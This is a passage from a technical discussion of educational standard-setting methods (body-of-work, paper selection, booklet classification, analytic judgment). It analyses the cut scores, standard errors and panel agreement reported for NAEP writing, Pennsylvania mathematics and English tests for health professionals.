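The standard error was about half a point in Massachusetts. Radwan and Rogers complain that body-of-work reports do not seem to give the standard deviation of individual panelists' cut scores, but readers can estimate it by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of panelists. The panel had 16 members, so the standard deviation was about 2 points on a test with a maximum of about 50.

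The other version starts from the pooled regression, which supplies a standard error for the intercept (σa), a standard error for the slope (σb) and the correlation between the two estimates (ρ). A Taylor expansion, which approximates −a/b by a straight line near the fitted values, gives

variance of the cut score ≈ σa²/b² + a²σb²/b⁴ − 2aρσaσb/b³

The standard error is the square root. In Massachusetts it was between 0.13 and 0.19 points.

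In the worked example, σa is 4.58, σb is 0.152 and ρ is −0.997. Before rounding, the three terms are 69.18, 69.13 and −137.89, which leave a variance of 0.41 and a standard error of 0.64 points. The correlation is close to −1 because the data determine the curve's position around 30 points well but its slope less precisely. A steeper slope therefore requires a lower intercept, and the two uncertainties almost cancel. Because of this, a hand calculation needs many decimal places. Radwan and Rogers print the formula with σb unsquared, which would give the worked example a standard error of nearly 20 points. The Massachusetts figures are so small that they almost certainly came from the correct version.

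The Taylor formula understates a panel's standard error because it treats every judgment as independent evidence. In the example of ten perfectly consistent panelists, the cut scores have a standard deviation of 3.0, so the panelist-based standard error is 0.95, but the Taylor formula gives 0.64 from the same classifications. A strict panelist is strict about all five samples, so five judgments from one person are weaker evidence of where the next panel would set the cut score than five judgments from five people. The gap was wider in Massachusetts, where the formula gave a standard error of 0.13 to 0.19 instead of 0.5. Since variance falls in proportion to the amount of independent evidence, the formula assumed roughly 7 to 15 times as much evidence as the spread of the panelists' cut scores supports.

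The panelist-based figure also misses some sources of error. The formula assumes that panelists reach their cut scores independently, but they have discussed the work, and discussion can narrow the spread of their cut scores without making the next panel any more likely to agree with this one. The panelists also all read the same folder, so if the samples around 43 points happened to be unusually good for their scores, everyone's cut score would be a little too low, and the spread would not show it.

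Radwan and Rogers do not settle which standard error to use, and they suggest that the choice may not matter because neither tends to exceed one point. The panelist-based one is clearly better for predicting what another panel would do, but it is probably still too small. Low standard errors can't show that the cut scores are close to the true ones, although Radwan and Rogers take them as a sign of this. Panelists who all misread a level description in the same way would produce a very small standard error around the wrong score.

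### A model for shared work

A mixed model can take account of both kinds of dependence. One common form adds two terms to the equation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × score + u + v

Here u is a panelist's leniency and v is how much better a work sample looks than is typical for its score. Both average zero, so −a/b is still the cut score for a typical panelist reading a typical sample. If ten panelists admire the same 30-point essay, that essay's v can account for their agreement, instead of it being counted as ten separate reasons to lower the cut score.

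The separate regressions for the national writing assessment did not account for panelists having read the same work. After seeing the results, the technical advisers recommended trying a mixed model, and Bay and colleagues compared the mixed model's cut scores with the medians.

| Grade | Level | Median of panelists' cut scores | Mixed model | Difference | Bootstrap standard error of the median |
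|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Basic | 120 | 119 | 1 | 3.10 |
| 8 | Proficient | 173 | 171 | 2 | 3.18 |
| 8 | Advanced | 211 | 211 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 12 | Basic | 122 | 121 | 1 | 2.74 |
| 12 | Proficient | 173 | 170 | 3 | 3.52 |
| 12 | Advanced | 210 | 208 | 2 | 1.06 |

According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the scale runs from 0 to 300 with a mean of 150. Measured Progress' *ALS Writing Process Report* on the same exercise shows that one unit of the underlying ability estimate, roughly a standard deviation among students, is about 35 points. The largest difference is therefore less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Even so, lowering the grade 12 Proficient cut score from 173 to 170 would raise the share of students at or above it from about 27% to about 30%, based on the percentages that Bay and colleagues report for different cut scores.

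To compute the bootstrap standard errors, staff drew a new panel at random from the real panelists' cut scores, with repeats allowed, and found its median. They did this 1,000 times and took the standard deviation of the medians. Bay and colleagues also used the Maritz–Jarrett method, which estimates the same quantity from a weighted sum of the panelists' cut scores in order of size. The two methods agree closely for half-panels of 13 or 14 people but not for the full panels of 27 and 28, where they give 6.08 and 1.06 for grade 12 Advanced.

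The Maritz–Jarrett figures for the full panels look doubtful, and the bootstrap figures seem safer to use. In five of the six cases, the Maritz–Jarrett figure for the full panel is larger than the figure for either half, although a median based on twice as many people should normally vary less. Bay and colleagues had to calculate the weights themselves because the published ones only cover smaller panels, so a numerical error is possible.

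Bay and colleagues conclude that every difference between the two sets of cut scores is well within one standard error. But their comparison lists the standard errors for Basic and Advanced in the opposite order from their detailed results. With the order corrected, as in the table above, the 2-point difference for grade 12 Advanced is nearly twice its bootstrap standard error. One standard error is also a lenient threshold, because both calculations use the same judgments and should differ much less than two separate panels would. The mixed model's cut score was lower in five cases and equal in the sixth, which suggests a small systematic difference. Still, the differences were at most 3 points, which is reassuring for agencies that prefer the simpler calculation. The mixed model would be more useful for estimating a realistic standard error than for changing the cut score.

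### Why pinpointing disappeared

Pinpointing was meant to make the cut score more precise by adding judgments where they matter most. In Massachusetts, the developers also computed the cut scores from the rangefinding judgments alone, and these differed from the pinpointed cut scores by 0.1 points for Advanced, 0.3 for Proficient and 0.0 for the lowest boundary. All three differences are smaller than the panelist-based standard error of half a point, and smaller than the effect of rounding 20.5 down to 20. That is little benefit for an extra day of the panel's time. The comparison shows that pinpointing hardly changed this panel's cut scores. It is weak evidence of whether pinpointing would have brought two panels closer together, because the same people made both sets of judgments and had already discussed the rangefinding samples.

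In the national writing pilot, staff divided the range of panelists' second-round cut scores for each level into 14 equal intervals and picked a work sample near each of the 15 endpoints. Regressions on these 15 samples gave very unstable cut scores, and Measured Progress concluded that precision had not improved as hoped. A likely reason is that samples bunched near a boundary give a weak slope, and fitting a separate curve for each panelist made this worse. Massachusetts could pool 80 judgments at each score, so the pilot may have failed more because of how it calculated cut scores than because panelists read work near the boundary.

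The technical advisers considered and rejected two repairs. The first was to use all 45 pinpointing samples in each regression, but panelists had only said whether a sample was, for instance, below Proficient, which could mean either Basic or Below Basic. The second was to combine the second and third rounds, but if a panelist's understanding of the level descriptions had changed after the second round, their earlier judgments would still have counted. The advisers instead recommended a third round of rangefinding with 50 new samples from across the scale.

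The new samples let panelists apply their standards to work they had not yet discussed. In grade 8, the median cut score for Advanced fell from 220 to 211, about four times the second round's bootstrap standard error of 2.06. Perhaps the new samples were better than old ones with the same scores. But panelists had also just learned that only 1.3% of students would reach Advanced at the old cut score, which may have led some of them to lower it. Staff changed the folder and supplied the percentages between the same two rounds, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

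## Paper selection and booklet classification

In paper selection, panelists choose boundary papers, and the cut score comes directly from those papers' scores, without a regression. American College Testing (ACT) used this method for the national writing assessment in 1992. In 1998 ACT tried booklet classification, in which panelists sorted complete test booklets into levels and could also call a booklet borderline.

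### Choosing boundary papers

*Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing Interim Report* (Loomis, Hanick and colleagues, 2000) describes how ACT later kept paper selection as a training exercise. Each panelist received 51 papers by grade 8 students: 18 stories, 18 informative pieces and 15 persuasive ones, with three papers at every possible score. Panelists first discussed, for example, how barely Proficient writing would differ from typical Proficient writing. They then chose boundary papers for each task, and looked up the papers' scores on a separate sheet only afterwards.

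Staff can get a cut score by averaging the scores of the chosen papers on each task and adding up the averages. In this invented example, four panelists each choose one paper per level on three tasks.

| Task | Top score | Barely Basic | Barely Proficient | Barely Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 6 | 2, 2, 3, 2 (mean 2.25) | 3, 4, 4, 4 (mean 3.75) | 5, 5, 6, 5 (mean 5.25) |
| Report | 6 | 2, 3, 3, 2 (mean 2.50) | 4, 4, 5, 4 (mean 4.25) | 5, 5, 6, 6 (mean 5.50) |
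| Letter | 5 | 2, 1, 2, 2 (mean 1.75) | 3, 3, 2, 3 (mean 2.75) | 5, 4, 4, 5 (mean 4.50) |
| Cut score | 17 | 6.50 | 10.75 | 15.25 |

A student needs 11 points to be Proficient. The panelists choose a real paper that scorers have already marked, so they don't have to estimate a number as they would in the extended Angoff method.

On the national assessment, each student writes on only a few of the tasks, so no student has a total to compare with the panel's. *Developing Achievement Levels on the 1998 NAEP in Civics and Writing* (Chen, Loomis and Fisher, 2000) explains how ACT solved this problem when panelists estimated scores directly. Staff found the point on the common scale where a statistical model predicted that students would, on average, earn the panel's total. The same conversion would work for the scores of papers that panelists choose.

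The conversion can set a cut score higher than panelists expect. Suppose they choose stories that earned 5 out of 6 as barely Advanced. The conversion then puts the cut score at the ability of students who would average 5 on such tasks. Many more students can write one paper worth 5 than can average 5 over every task, because even good writers have bad days. The Advanced cut score may therefore be too high for almost all students, even though the panel easily found papers it considered Advanced.

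### The 1992 writing exercise

In July 1992, American College Testing (ACT) brought 66 teachers, other educators and members of the public to St. Louis for five days to set three cut scores in each of grades 4, 8 and 12. *Description of Writing Achievement Levels-Setting Process and Proposed Achievement Level Definitions* describes the steps. Panelists took the test, used sample papers to work out what the level definitions meant in practice, trained for the task and selected papers. They then reviewed the level descriptions and picked papers to illustrate each level. ACT judged the cut scores logical and consistent across levels within each grade and across grades within each level. The panelists rated the experience very positively.

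The National Assessment Governing Board needed the exercise to go well because technical experts had severely criticized its first achievement levels, set for the 1990 mathematics test. In November 1992, *NAEP Weighing 1st Standards for Reading, Writing* (Rothman, 1992) reported that the board's executive director was very satisfied with the process so far. ACT's project director was more cautious. Two separate panels in one of ACT's studies had reached essentially the same judgments, but the project director said that some people would call such results very reliable and others somewhat unreliable, since the field had no standard for deciding.

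Loomis and colleagues report that 85.0% of grade 8 students reached Basic, 54.4% reached Proficient and 0.1% reached Advanced. If scores follow a bell curve, Proficient covered about 3.2 standard deviations of student ability and Basic only 0.9. Cut scores can be in a sensible order and still divide students very unevenly. The conversion from papers to ability may partly explain why so few students reached Advanced.

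In early 1998, another panel estimated average scores for borderline students, using the same 1992 test data. (The published date is 1997, but ACT's advisers were still planning the trial that December.) The panel's final cut scores put 83.0% of students at Basic or above, 14.9% at Proficient or above and 0.009% at Advanced. The large fall at Proficient, from 54.4% to 14.9%, can't be attributed to the method alone, because ACT had also changed the level descriptions and the calculation, left out two longer tasks, recruited panelists locally and cut the meeting from five days to two.

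### How the pool of papers affects the cut score

Since the training packets had equal numbers of papers at every score, a panelist who chose blindly would on average pick a 3.5 on a six-point task and a 3 on a five-point task. Over the three tasks in the example, those averages add up to 10 points, whichever level the panelist was looking for. Mistakes therefore pull all the cut scores toward the middle of the pool. If the panelists in the example chose blindly one time in five, the Basic cut score would rise from 6.5 to 7.2, and the Advanced cut score would fall from 15.25 to 14.2. Recruiting more panelists would not remove this shift. Its size depends partly on which papers staff include, because a pool with a different mix of scores would have a different middle.

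Drawing papers at random from all students would leave very few near the higher boundaries. In the early 1998 trial, ACT wanted to show panelists complete booklets with scores close to their provisional cut scores, but none of the 100 booklets it had drawn at random scored high enough for Advanced. An even spread of scores helps but still leaves gaps. A panelist who thinks that Proficient begins between a 3 and a 4 has to choose a 3, a 4, or one of each.

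Paper selection also assumes that panelists and scorers value the same qualities. If they don't, a panelist might choose a paper with a score of 4 as barely Proficient and one with a score of 3 as barely Advanced. Averaging over the panel can hide such a reversal. Panelists in the early 1998 trial had trouble reconciling some papers' scores with the scoring guides. They also struggled to relate the guides to the level descriptions, understandably, since the guides came from 1992 and the descriptions were new. According to Chen and colleagues' notes from ACT's technical advisers, the guides focused on measurable features of writing and the descriptions on more qualitative ones.

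Expert judgments and the original ratings can disagree widely. In *A Standard Setting Exercise*, experts judged whether writers should pass, and a writer with a rating of 6 came out as a more certain pass than one with a rating of 11. According to the analysis, this casts doubt on the original ratings. It also means that a chosen paper's score may be a poor measure of the standard the panelist had in mind.

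### Sorting whole booklets in 1998

From 1994 on, ACT set the national assessment's cut scores by having panelists estimate how borderline students would do on each question. Critics, including the National Academy of Education, doubted that anyone could make such estimates accurately, so ACT ran field trials of other methods before the 1998 civics and writing exercises. Only the second writing trial included booklet classification. The civics trials, which Loomis, Hanick and colleagues (2000) describe in *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Civics Interim Report*, tested other methods. Writing seemed well suited to judging whole booklets because each booklet contained just two essays.

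ACT's technical advisers disagreed about whether panelists should see the scores. Some thought scores would counter a tendency to set high cut scores and to let one weak essay decide the level. Others worried that panelists would spend their time arguing about the scoring. ACT left the scores off but arranged the booklets from lowest to highest score. It told panelists about the order and said their classifications did not have to follow it.

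The trial took place in Iowa City on July 8 and 9, 1998, with 40 panelists, 30 of them teachers, in four groups of ten. Two groups classified booklets in two rounds. The other two used a new method devised by the measurement specialist Mark Reckase. These panelists estimated borderline students' average score on each task, compared their estimates with a chart of the scores expected of students at each point on the scale, and then chose one row of the chart for each cut score. For each method, one group learned after every round what percentage of students would reach each level, and the other learned only at the end.

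Each panelist in the classification groups read 40 booklets and sorted them into seven categories: Below Basic, Borderline Basic, Basic, Borderline Proficient, Proficient, Borderline Advanced and Advanced. (Chen and colleagues report 36 booklets.) "Borderline" meant the lower edge of a level. Each panelist shared ten booklets with the neighbor on one side and another ten with the neighbor on the other, so they could discuss them between rounds. A group of ten panelists therefore needed 300 different booklets, and no booklet had more than two readers in the group.

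The first round allows a fair comparison between groups, because nobody had yet received any results. On a scale with a standard deviation of 14 points among students, the two classification groups' cut scores differed by 1.6 points for Basic, 3.5 for Proficient and 7.4 for Advanced. The two groups that estimated scores differed by 15.4, 14.8 and 6.2 points. This is encouraging for booklet classification, but there was only one pair of groups per method, and putting the booklets in order may have steered both classification groups toward similar answers. They did not follow the order strictly, though, and put some booklets in higher levels than booklets ranked above them.

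### Four calculations from the same judgments

ACT calculated the cut scores in four ways. The borderline average is the mean score of the booklets that a panelist called borderline for a level, as in paper selection. The collapsed calculation merges each borderline category with its level, such as Borderline Proficient with Proficient, and finds the score that misplaces the fewest booklets from adjacent levels, much as in the contrasting-groups method. The weighted calculation averages these two results, weighting each by the number of booklets it uses. Cubic regression fits a curve to the scores across the seven categories and uses the curve's values at the borderline categories as the cut scores.

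These are the cut scores after the second round, averaged over the panelists in each group. Only group A, not group B, had seen the percentages of students at each level.

| Calculation | Basic, A | Basic, B | Proficient, A | Proficient, B | Advanced, A | Advanced, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 129.0 | 127.6 | 151.9 | 151.4 | 197.3 | 189.3 |
| Borderline average | 135.9 | 138.9 | 169.5 | 162.1 | 191.6 | 191.6 |
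| Weighted | 131.6 | 131.5 | 156.8 | 154.3 | 196.5 | 190.0 |
| Cubic regression | 137.6 | 135.7 | 167.4 | 163.9 | 192.9 | 189.7 |

For group A, the borderline average puts the Proficient cut score 17.6 points higher than the collapsed calculation does. With bell-shaped student scores averaging 155, about 59% of students would reach Proficient at the lower cut score and 15% at the higher one. The choice of calculation mattered far more than which of the two groups made the judgments.

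Loomis and colleagues write that the borderline and collapsed cut scores should in theory have been about equal, but this is true only if panelists use the borderline category for a narrow range of scores. Suppose a panelist reads booklets at five-point intervals and calls those from 130 to 145 Basic, those from 150 to 165 Borderline Proficient and those from 170 to 180 Proficient. The borderline average is 157.5, in the middle of the borderline range. The collapsed cut score is 147.5, at the bottom of that range, because the borderline booklets now count as Proficient. The two results are 10 points apart even though the panelist classified the booklets consistently.

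The panelists seem to have used a wide borderline range. The weights implied by the published averages suggest that about four in ten of the booklets placed anywhere in the Basic or Proficient levels were classified as Borderline Proficient. Cubic regression also estimates the middle of the borderline range, which would explain why its results are all within about 3 points of the borderline averages.

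At Advanced, group A's results went in the opposite direction: the collapsed cut score was 5.7 points higher, probably because panelists put few booklets in Advanced. When the scores of adjacent levels overlap, a calculation that minimizes misplaced booklets favors the level with more booklets, so it will move the cut score up into the range of scores of a small Advanced group. Adding more high-scoring booklets could have lowered the cut score without any panelist changing their standard.

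Most of this confusion came from the borderline categories. A body-of-work panel does not use them, so its cut score can only mean the boundary between two adjacent levels. ACT could also have decided before the trial whether "borderline" meant the start of a level or a zone around it, and trained panelists to use that meaning.

### Why ACT dropped the method

Before the trial, the technical advisers wanted a calculation that used all the booklets, not only the borderline ones. After the trial, they judged both the collapsed calculation and cubic regression unsound. That left no calculation they would support, and they recommended against using booklet classification in the next stage of research.

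ACT's other reasons included the enormous job of selecting, copying and distributing the booklets. In ACT's earlier studies, classifying booklets had produced higher cut scores than estimating scores question by question, and panelists had often found nothing they considered Advanced. In this trial the Advanced cut scores were lower than with the Reckase method, but ACT thought this was probably because panelists knew the last booklets had the highest scores, and it did not expect the result to be repeated. Earlier research also suggested that panelists did not let a strong essay make up for a weak one, whereas the assessment's scale does.

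The panelists' behavior does not support Chen and colleagues' view that booklet classification was probably the most mentally demanding method ACT had tested. Loomis and colleagues observed that the task did not appear very challenging, although panelists using the Reckase method found theirs easier to apply. When asked whether they would sign a statement recommending their cut scores, 2 of 19 panelists in the classification groups said no, compared with 6 of 18 in the other groups.

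The percentages of students at each level confused some of the classification panelists. They had put more than 1% of their booklets in the top two categories, and a real student had written each one, so they expected more than 1% of students to be in those categories. Staff reminded them several times that the 40 booklets did not represent the nation's students, but the panelists still found the figures hard to reconcile.

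For the 1998 writing levels, ACT went back to estimates for each task and kept Reckase's charts as feedback. Loomis and Hanick (2000), in *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing*, report that 88 panelists made three rounds of estimates during a five-day meeting. Paper selection had been the fallback if the trials proved inconclusive, but ACT did not return to it.

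## Analytic judgment: classifying each part and adding up

American College Testing went back to having panelists estimate borderline students' scores one task at a time. Barbara Plake and Ronald Hambleton also took one task at a time in their analytic judgment method, but they had panelists classify real answers and then added up the cut scores for the tasks. Abbott describes the procedure and criticizes Plake and Hambleton's main trial of it.

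### Twelve categories

The method uses four levels, called Novice, Apprentice, Proficient and Advanced in the trial. Panelists place each answer in the low, medium or high part of a level, which makes 12 categories. They classify the answers to the first task on their own, discuss the ones they disagree about, revise their classifications if they wish, and move on to the next task. They don't see the scores, and staff reorder the papers between tasks. Panelists therefore don't get the help that body-of-work panelists often get from reading samples in score order.

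Only classifications next to a boundary affect the cut scores. To find where Proficient begins on a task, staff average the scores already given to the answers that panelists called high Apprentice or low Proficient. If three high Apprentice answers had scores of 2, 2 and 3, and two low Proficient answers had scores of 2 and 3, the cut score would be 12/5 = 2.4. An answer that three panelists put in these categories counts three times.

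The calculation resembles the borderline average from the 1998 booklet trial, but here the two categories lie on either side of the boundary, so their average should fall close to it if panelists use both about equally.

### The Pennsylvania study

Plake and Hambleton tried the method on Pennsylvania's grade 8 mathematics test with 11 mathematics teachers and 3 school administrators. They divided the panelists into four groups of three or four and gave each group 50 student papers covering the full range of scores. Each group judged 75 multiple-choice questions and four written problems. Two of the written problems were the same for every group, and the other two differed.

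These are the groups' cut scores for the first common problem, which scorers had marked from 1 to 4. The number in brackets is how many classifications each cut score is based on.

| Level | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | 1.27 (22) | 1.28 (46) | 1.27 (55) | 1.30 (10) | 1.28 |
| Proficient | 2.27 (37) | 2.53 (32) | 2.68 (28) | 2.30 (20) | 2.44 |
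| Advanced | 3.13 (16) | 3.69 (18) | 3.91 (24) | 3.29 (21) | 3.54 |

For Advanced, the weighted mean is

(16 × 3.13 + 18 × 3.69 + 24 × 3.91 + 21 × 3.29)/(16 + 18 + 24 + 21) = 279.43/79 = 3.54

The bracketed numbers in Abbott's table must count classifications, although they are labeled as papers, because group C's numbers for two categories total 55 and it had only 50 papers. The published means match weights based on the number of classifications, although Abbott attributes the weighting to the different sizes of the groups. A group therefore has more influence if it uses the boundary categories more often. On the second common problem, group B made 66 classifications near the Proficient boundary and group D made 21, so group B's cut score of 2.33 counted about three times as much as group D's 3.00, though nothing about the groups' expertise justifies that difference.

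The multiple-choice questions needed another procedure, because a chosen option gives panelists little to judge. Panelists predicted whether a typical student in each category would answer each question correctly. Staff counted the yes predictions for the two categories beside each boundary and averaged the counts. This gave multiple-choice cut scores of 24.21 for Apprentice, 46.11 for Proficient and 65.57 for Advanced. Adding the written problems gave final cut scores of 30.03, 54.91 and 78.03.

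The written problems contributed only about 6, 9 and 12 points. More than 80% of each cut score came from predictions about imagined students, the kind of judgment that reading real work was supposed to replace.

### How far the groups differed

Plake and Hambleton reported high agreement within and between groups. Abbott disagrees, citing the Advanced cut scores on the first common problem, which were 3.13 in group A and 3.91 in group C, a difference of about a fifth of the 4-point scale. On the second common problem, the same groups' Advanced cut scores were 3.19 and 3.95, a difference of 0.76. That comparison is less certain because Abbott's table gives group A the same counts and the same Apprentice and Proficient cut scores on both problems, so somebody may have copied part of a row by mistake.

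Abbott also complains that Plake and Hambleton gave no measure of reliability, such as each panelist's consistency, the agreement between panelists or a standard error. A rough standard error can be calculated from the four groups' cut scores. The table below adds each group's multiple-choice cut score to its cut scores for the two common problems. The highest possible total is 83 if both problems have a maximum of 4 points. The last row is the standard error, calculated as the standard deviation of the four totals divided by √4.

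| Group | Apprentice | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.50 + 2.54 = 22.04 | 46.00 + 4.54 = 50.54 | 67.00 + 6.32 = 73.32 |
| B | 28.13 + 2.91 = 31.04 | 47.25 + 4.86 = 52.11 | 63.63 + 7.10 = 70.73 |
| C | 26.63 + 2.94 = 29.57 | 48.50 + 5.41 = 53.91 | 66.50 + 7.86 = 74.36 |
| D | 20.50 + 2.85 = 23.35 | 41.50 + 5.30 = 46.80 | 65.50 + 6.69 = 72.19 |
| Standard error of the mean | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

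The groups were 9 points apart on Apprentice and less than 4 points apart on Advanced, even though their judgments of the written problems differed most on Advanced. Nearly all of the disagreement about Apprentice came from the multiple-choice predictions. On a test made up only of long tasks, the differences that Abbott points out would matter much more. Group C set the highest Advanced cut score on both common problems and group A set the lowest, so adding the two problems doubled the gap between these groups instead of canceling errors.

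Abbott also criticizes the small size of the groups and wants to see the method tried with panels of 20 or more. Hambleton writes more generally that splitting a panel into independent subpanels is an inexpensive way to check whether other people would set similar cut scores, but that each subpanel is then smaller than the number recommended for setting them. The small groups are a reason to expect a wide spread, but a single panel of 14 would have produced only one set of cut scores and hidden these differences.

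Small groups cause a more serious problem when few answers fall near a boundary. On one of the problems that differed between groups, group D had only three classifications near the Apprentice boundary. These gave an Apprentice cut score of 2.00, higher than the group's Proficient cut score of 1.72. On the other such problem, group A's Apprentice and Proficient cut scores were both 1.00. Abbott notes only that the cut scores for these problems generally rose from level to level.

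### Predicting yes or no

Abbott considers the multiple-choice procedure the method's main weakness. A panelist who must answer yes or no in effect gives each question a probability of 0% or 100%. Suppose a borderline student has a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of answering three questions correctly. The student will earn 2.4 points on average, but a panelist who says yes whenever success is more likely than failure will predict 3. If the chances are 40%, 30% and 20%, the student will earn 0.9 points on average and the panelist will predict 0. As a result, high cut scores come out too high and low ones too low. Abbott cites research by Mark Reckase and Luz Bay that found this pattern at the highest and lowest levels.

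The Pennsylvania results may show it too. If the questions had four options each, a student who guessed on all 75 would average about 19 points. Group A put the multiple-choice cut score for Apprentice at 19.5 and group D put it at 20.5. It seems unlikely that either group meant to place students who were guessing in Apprentice, but a panelist who says no to a hard question gives no credit for lucky guesses.

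Abbott's other objections concern the study more than the method. Plake and Hambleton did not explain how they chose the panelists. They also left out some of the test's questions, so nobody could compare their cut scores with the ones Pennsylvania used. The panelists rated their confidence in the cut scores at 3.4 out of 4, but this doesn't show that another panel would set the same ones.

### Later versions

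Plake and Hambleton also proposed a seven-category version. It merges the two categories on either side of each boundary into one "between" category, the two lowest categories into another, and the two highest into another. Pill and McNamara (2016), in *How much is enough*, used this version for the speaking part of the Occupational English Test, which health professionals trained abroad can take to register in Australia. Citing a handbook by Cizek and Bunch, they report that merging the categories barely changes the cut scores and that simple averaging works about as well as other calculations.

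The speaking test has no multiple-choice questions, so the yes/no problem doesn't arise. Panels of 13 for medicine, 18 for nursing and 8 for physiotherapy listened to recorded role-plays. They discussed four to six recordings in a workshop and afterwards classified 20 more without group discussion. Their judgments were therefore more independent than those of the Pennsylvania groups, who discussed the answers they had classified differently. However, each panelist gave one classification to a whole performance, so there were no classifications of separate tasks to add up.

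Pill and McNamara also report some of the statistics that Abbott found missing. Reliability was 0.92 for medicine, 0.94 for nursing and 0.89 for physiotherapy. These values are high, but they describe how well the ratings distinguish better performances from worse ones. A second panel could put the performances in the same order and still set a higher cut score. Pill and McNamara had chosen recordings from a range of levels, which makes the performances easier to tell apart. Checks on individual panelists found one unusually lenient, one unusually severe and five inconsistent. Between them, the panelists placed one doctor's performance in five of the seven categories.

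The larger panels did not solve the problem of having too little data near a boundary. So few physiotherapy performances fell between the two lowest levels that Pill and McNamara could not set that cut score. Adding more panelists to hear the same recordings might not have helped, because the panel needed more weak performances.

A different modification guarantees that every boundary has data. O'Neill, Buckendahl and colleagues (2007), in *Recommending a Nursing-specific Passing Standard for the IELTS Examination*, asked 28 panelists how much English a newly licensed nurse needs in the United States. IELTS is an international English test scored from 0 to 9. For each writing task, every panelist picked the three worst competent performances and the three best incompetent ones, and the average score of the six was that panelist's cut score. This gives every panelist equal weight, regardless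 of how many performances they would have called borderline. But panelists must choose performances even when none is close to their boundary.

The second-round cut scores were 5.3 and 5.4 for the two writing tasks, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.35 among panelists. IELTS gives the second task twice the weight of the first, so the cut score for writing was 5.3/3 + 5.4 × 2/3, or about 5.4. With 28 panelists, the standard error for each task was less than 0.1. But candidates could receive only whole-number scores for writing, so someone had to choose between 5 and 6, and that choice mattered far more than the uncertainty in the panel's average.

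For listening and reading, O'Neill and colleagues kept the yes/no predictions, but between rounds they showed panelists how more than 8,000 test takers had done on each question. This information made little difference for listening, but for reading it lowered the average cut score and increased the spread. Such information can correct a panelist who misjudges how hard a question is, but the panelist must still record a 60% chance of a correct answer as a yes.

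Reporting a standard error would not fully answer Abbott either. Lim (2022), in *English Language Standards for Internationally Educated Nurses*, used paper selection for the speaking part of the Occupational English Test. The 11 panelists' average had a standard error of 0.35 points, well under half the test's measurement error. Lim took this as a sign that another exercise would probably give the same result. But the panel's cut score converted to 320 on the reporting scale, whereas an earlier exercise had recommended 350. The panelists also heard the recordings in order from lowest to highest score, which probably helped them agree.

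### What adding up takes for granted

The sum of the task cut scores is the total for a student whose work is borderline on every task. Most students who reach that total do better than borderline on some tasks and worse on others, and the sum does not distinguish between these patterns. Adding the cut scores therefore makes the scoring compensatory, meaning that a good answer to one problem can make up for a poor answer to another, even though the panelists never considered whether it should.

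As in paper selection, adding up puts fewer students in the highest level than panelists might expect, and it also shrinks the lowest level. Suppose a test has four equally weighted tasks with bell-shaped scores, and the scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. If 10% of answers to each task are good enough for Advanced, the boundary on each task is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A student's average over the four tasks varies less than a score on one task, with a standard deviation √((1 + 3 × 0.5)/4) = 0.79 times as large. The same boundary is therefore 1.28/0.79 = 1.62 standard deviations above the mean for the average, and only about 5% of students reach it. Similarly, if 90% of answers to each task reach Apprentice, about 95% of students do. The effect is stronger when the tasks are less closely related.

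In analytic judgment, panelists see one answer at a time, so they never have to decide which level fits a student with three superb answers and an ordinary one. Holistic judgment is therefore better suited to level descriptions that cover the student's work as a whole. Analytic judgment works better when a level should mean the same thing on every task, or when complete samples are too long to keep in mind.

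An agency can also openly choose the rule for combining parts. A chapter published by the Council of Europe repeats a complaint from 2000 that such rules have received little attention in the testing literature, though they greatly affect the final decisions. The nursing committee that received the IELTS panel's recommendations did discuss such rules. O'Neill and colleagues explain that compensatory scoring makes sense when the parts measure one underlying ability and their scores are at least moderately correlated. Conjunctive scoring makes sense when each part is essential. It passes fewer incompetent candidates but also fails more competent ones. A competent candidate with an independent 90% chance of passing each of four parts would pass all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

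The committee combined the two rules, requiring 6.5 overall and at least 6.0 in each part. A nurse with scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5 averages 6.5 but fails because of the 5, and a nurse with 6 in every part fails because the average is too low. The panel's own cut scores were 6.5 for listening, 6.5 for reading, 5.6 for speaking and 5.4 for writing, which average 6.0, half a point below the committee's overall requirement. The committee had also looked at the standards set by other countries and professions, and it openly made the decision as a matter of policy.

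### Fatal flaws and unstated rules

Holistic judgment can deal with a flaw that no scoring rule anticipated. Suppose a doctor writes a clear, well-organized referral letter but leaves out the patient's drug allergy. A scorer who marks organization, grammar and content separately might take off a point or two. A panelist reading the whole letter might reject it, while another might decide that the omission is a clinical mistake unrelated to the doctor's English. Each panelist records only a level, so staff can't tell which rule either one used.

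Davidson (2018), in *How Valid are Domain Experts' Judgments of Workplace Communication*, studied this with 18 medical professionals who set cut scores for the writing part of the Occupational English Test. Some thought aloud as they judged referral letters. They mostly attended to what the test is meant to measure, such as organization, expression and awareness of the reader. But the writer's clinical competence influenced a minority of decisions, although Australian rules require language and clinical skill to be assessed separately. Pill and McNamara had told their panelists to ignore clinical knowledge but could not tell how far the panelists had done so. If panelists think aloud or write down the reason for each rejection, an agency can at least separate flaws that should count from those that should not.

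Even a legitimate veto can unintentionally raise the cut score for everyone when staff turn holistic judgments into a cut score on the total. Suppose 60% of judgments of ordinary samples at a certain total are "Proficient or above". If one sample in five at that total has a fatal flaw and every panelist rejects it, the share falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%. That is below one half, so the cut score rises above that total. Some students without the flaw now miss Proficient, and a student with the flaw can still reach it by earning a few more points elsewhere. If a flaw should rule out a level, the agency needs a separate requirement like the nursing committee's minimum scores.

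Writing out a complete set of such requirements is difficult. *Setting performance standards for National Board assessments*, a 2008 chapter on certifying American schoolteachers, describes an attempt to do so with the dominant profile method, in which panelists state which combinations of scores should pass. The method was extremely flexible, but it proved too complex and made deserving candidates more likely to fail. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards instead used judgmental policy capturing, in which panelists rate many sets of scores and a statistical model infers how much weight they give to each part. This task is closer to everyday judgment, and others can inspect the weights. The method may still miss a rare fatal flaw if none of the sets of scores contains it.

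## How far panels agree

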